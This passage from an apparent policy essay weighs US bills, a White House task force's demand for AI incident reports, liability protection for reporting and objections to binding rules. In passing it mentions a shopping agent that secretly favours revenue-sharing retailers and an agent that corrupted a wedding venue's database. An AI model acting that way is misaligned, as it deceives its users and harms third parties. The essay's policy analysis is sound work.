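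The bill would deal directly with the shopping agent that secretly favours retailers sharing revenue with its developer, because that is self-dealing. It would also make voluntary work on standards more important, since NIST would identify or develop protocols for verifying an agent's identity and its user's consent. But the bill does not specify whether the user, the hotel or the provider pays for an agent's mistake, such as booking a room at three times the expected price when the user asked for "a good hotel in New York". Nor would it cover the shop's refund agent, which works for the shop and not for the customer. Loyalty to a user can also harm outsiders, as it did the couple who lost their wedding venue.

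Three other proposals would let the federal government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. MONITOR would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders. That power would take effect almost immediately, while most of SAFE's other provisions would take 18 months to apply. SAFE also contains liability rules. None of the three has passed, and they face the same January deadline as the liability bills.

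### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The White House has tried to obtain incident reports without a new law. On 9 October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had announced days earlier, told AI companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and fix any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification or a failure to take responsibility. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

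Despite the warning, Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents, and a task force cannot create that duty by announcing it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's first formal meeting did not cover new laws or rules. The Force builds on an accord that six AI companies signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". Daws (2026) says in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, which would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care unless someone outside the industry could impose penalties.

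A week after the demand, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices that include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, but companies are not required to follow them.

The Force has indirect power through its members. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, heads the FTC, which can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions. The government also has influence as a large customer. In March 2026 the Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The dispute did not concern incident reports, but other developers will have noticed it. This kind of pressure can work quickly, but it is unpredictable because a company cannot look up what it must report, to whom or by when. It is also weaker against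 companies that sell nothing to the government.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

By November the Force had reportedly changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software company's news page, says the Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage companies to report critical incidents voluntarily. Fear of liability may discourage such reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe exactly what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a claimant or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

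Aviation has long protected people who report safety problems, and LawAI suggests that the EU consider something similar. The protection should cover reporting, not the harm itself. If a developer reported that its agent had corrupted a wedding venue's database, a regulator might reasonably waive the fine for the incident, but the venue should still be able to sue for its $60,000 in repairs. Federal agencies cannot waive that claim or stop a state attorney general from suing, so a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to say as little as possible.

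The Force has since set a deadline of 31 December for developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Some will probably comply because they have a reason to stay on good terms with the White House. From 2028, Illinois will legally require its developers to have an annual outside audit, whatever their relationship with the White House.

### Objections to binding rules

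Opponents of binding rules often start with cost. For a short incident report the cost is small. Suppose a lawyer and an engineer each spend four hours on a notice, at $200 an hour:

8 × $200 = $1,600

A developer that filed 50 reports a year would spend $80,000, a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models. But if the shop had to file one for every misdirected £40 refund, each report would cost many times the loss. Reporting duties for deployers should therefore start at a higher level of harm, or let deployers combine small errors in one periodic report. Arnold and Llerena also suggest a brief notice followed by a full account, so that engineers can deal with the incident before they write it up in detail.

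A better objection is that AI changes rapidly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policy, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. Existing laws already show the first problem. The EU's definition of a serious incident fits the systems its drafters had in mind before ChatGPT. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and public information does not establish whether the main model in the Hugging Face incident passed that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less computing power and fall below the threshold.

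This is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against a duty to report. A law requiring developers to report any cyberattack by their models would not become outdated when the models changed, and an agency could add new kinds of incident by regulation. SB 53 is partly an attempt to avoid the dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices while requiring them to disclose the evidence. Officials can then use that evidence when they write later rules.

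Overlapping laws are a nuisance, but companies can manage some of the overlap. The three state laws use essentially the same definition, so a developer could usually send the same information to all three states within 72 hours. The EU's definition and scope are different, so an incident might be reportable under EU law but not in California. A federal law could replace the state rules with a single standard, as the July draft of the FRONTIER Act would have done. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court had struck down the new federal duties in that draft, the part overriding the state laws could have survived, and neither federal nor state law would have required reports. None of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

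The hardest objection to answer may be that regulators lack expertise. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, and Arnold and Llerena accept that states will often lack the resources and expertise to deal with matters of national security. An agency gains little from receiving 500 technical reports if nobody there can understand them. But expertise is easier to acquire than legal authority. METR's researchers knew how to investigate OpenAI's agents but had to accept the company's limits on what they could examine. Alabama's attorney general can demand the documents but may need help to interpret them. A regulator with the power to compel access and the money to bring in outside researchers would have both the authority and the expertise to investigate.
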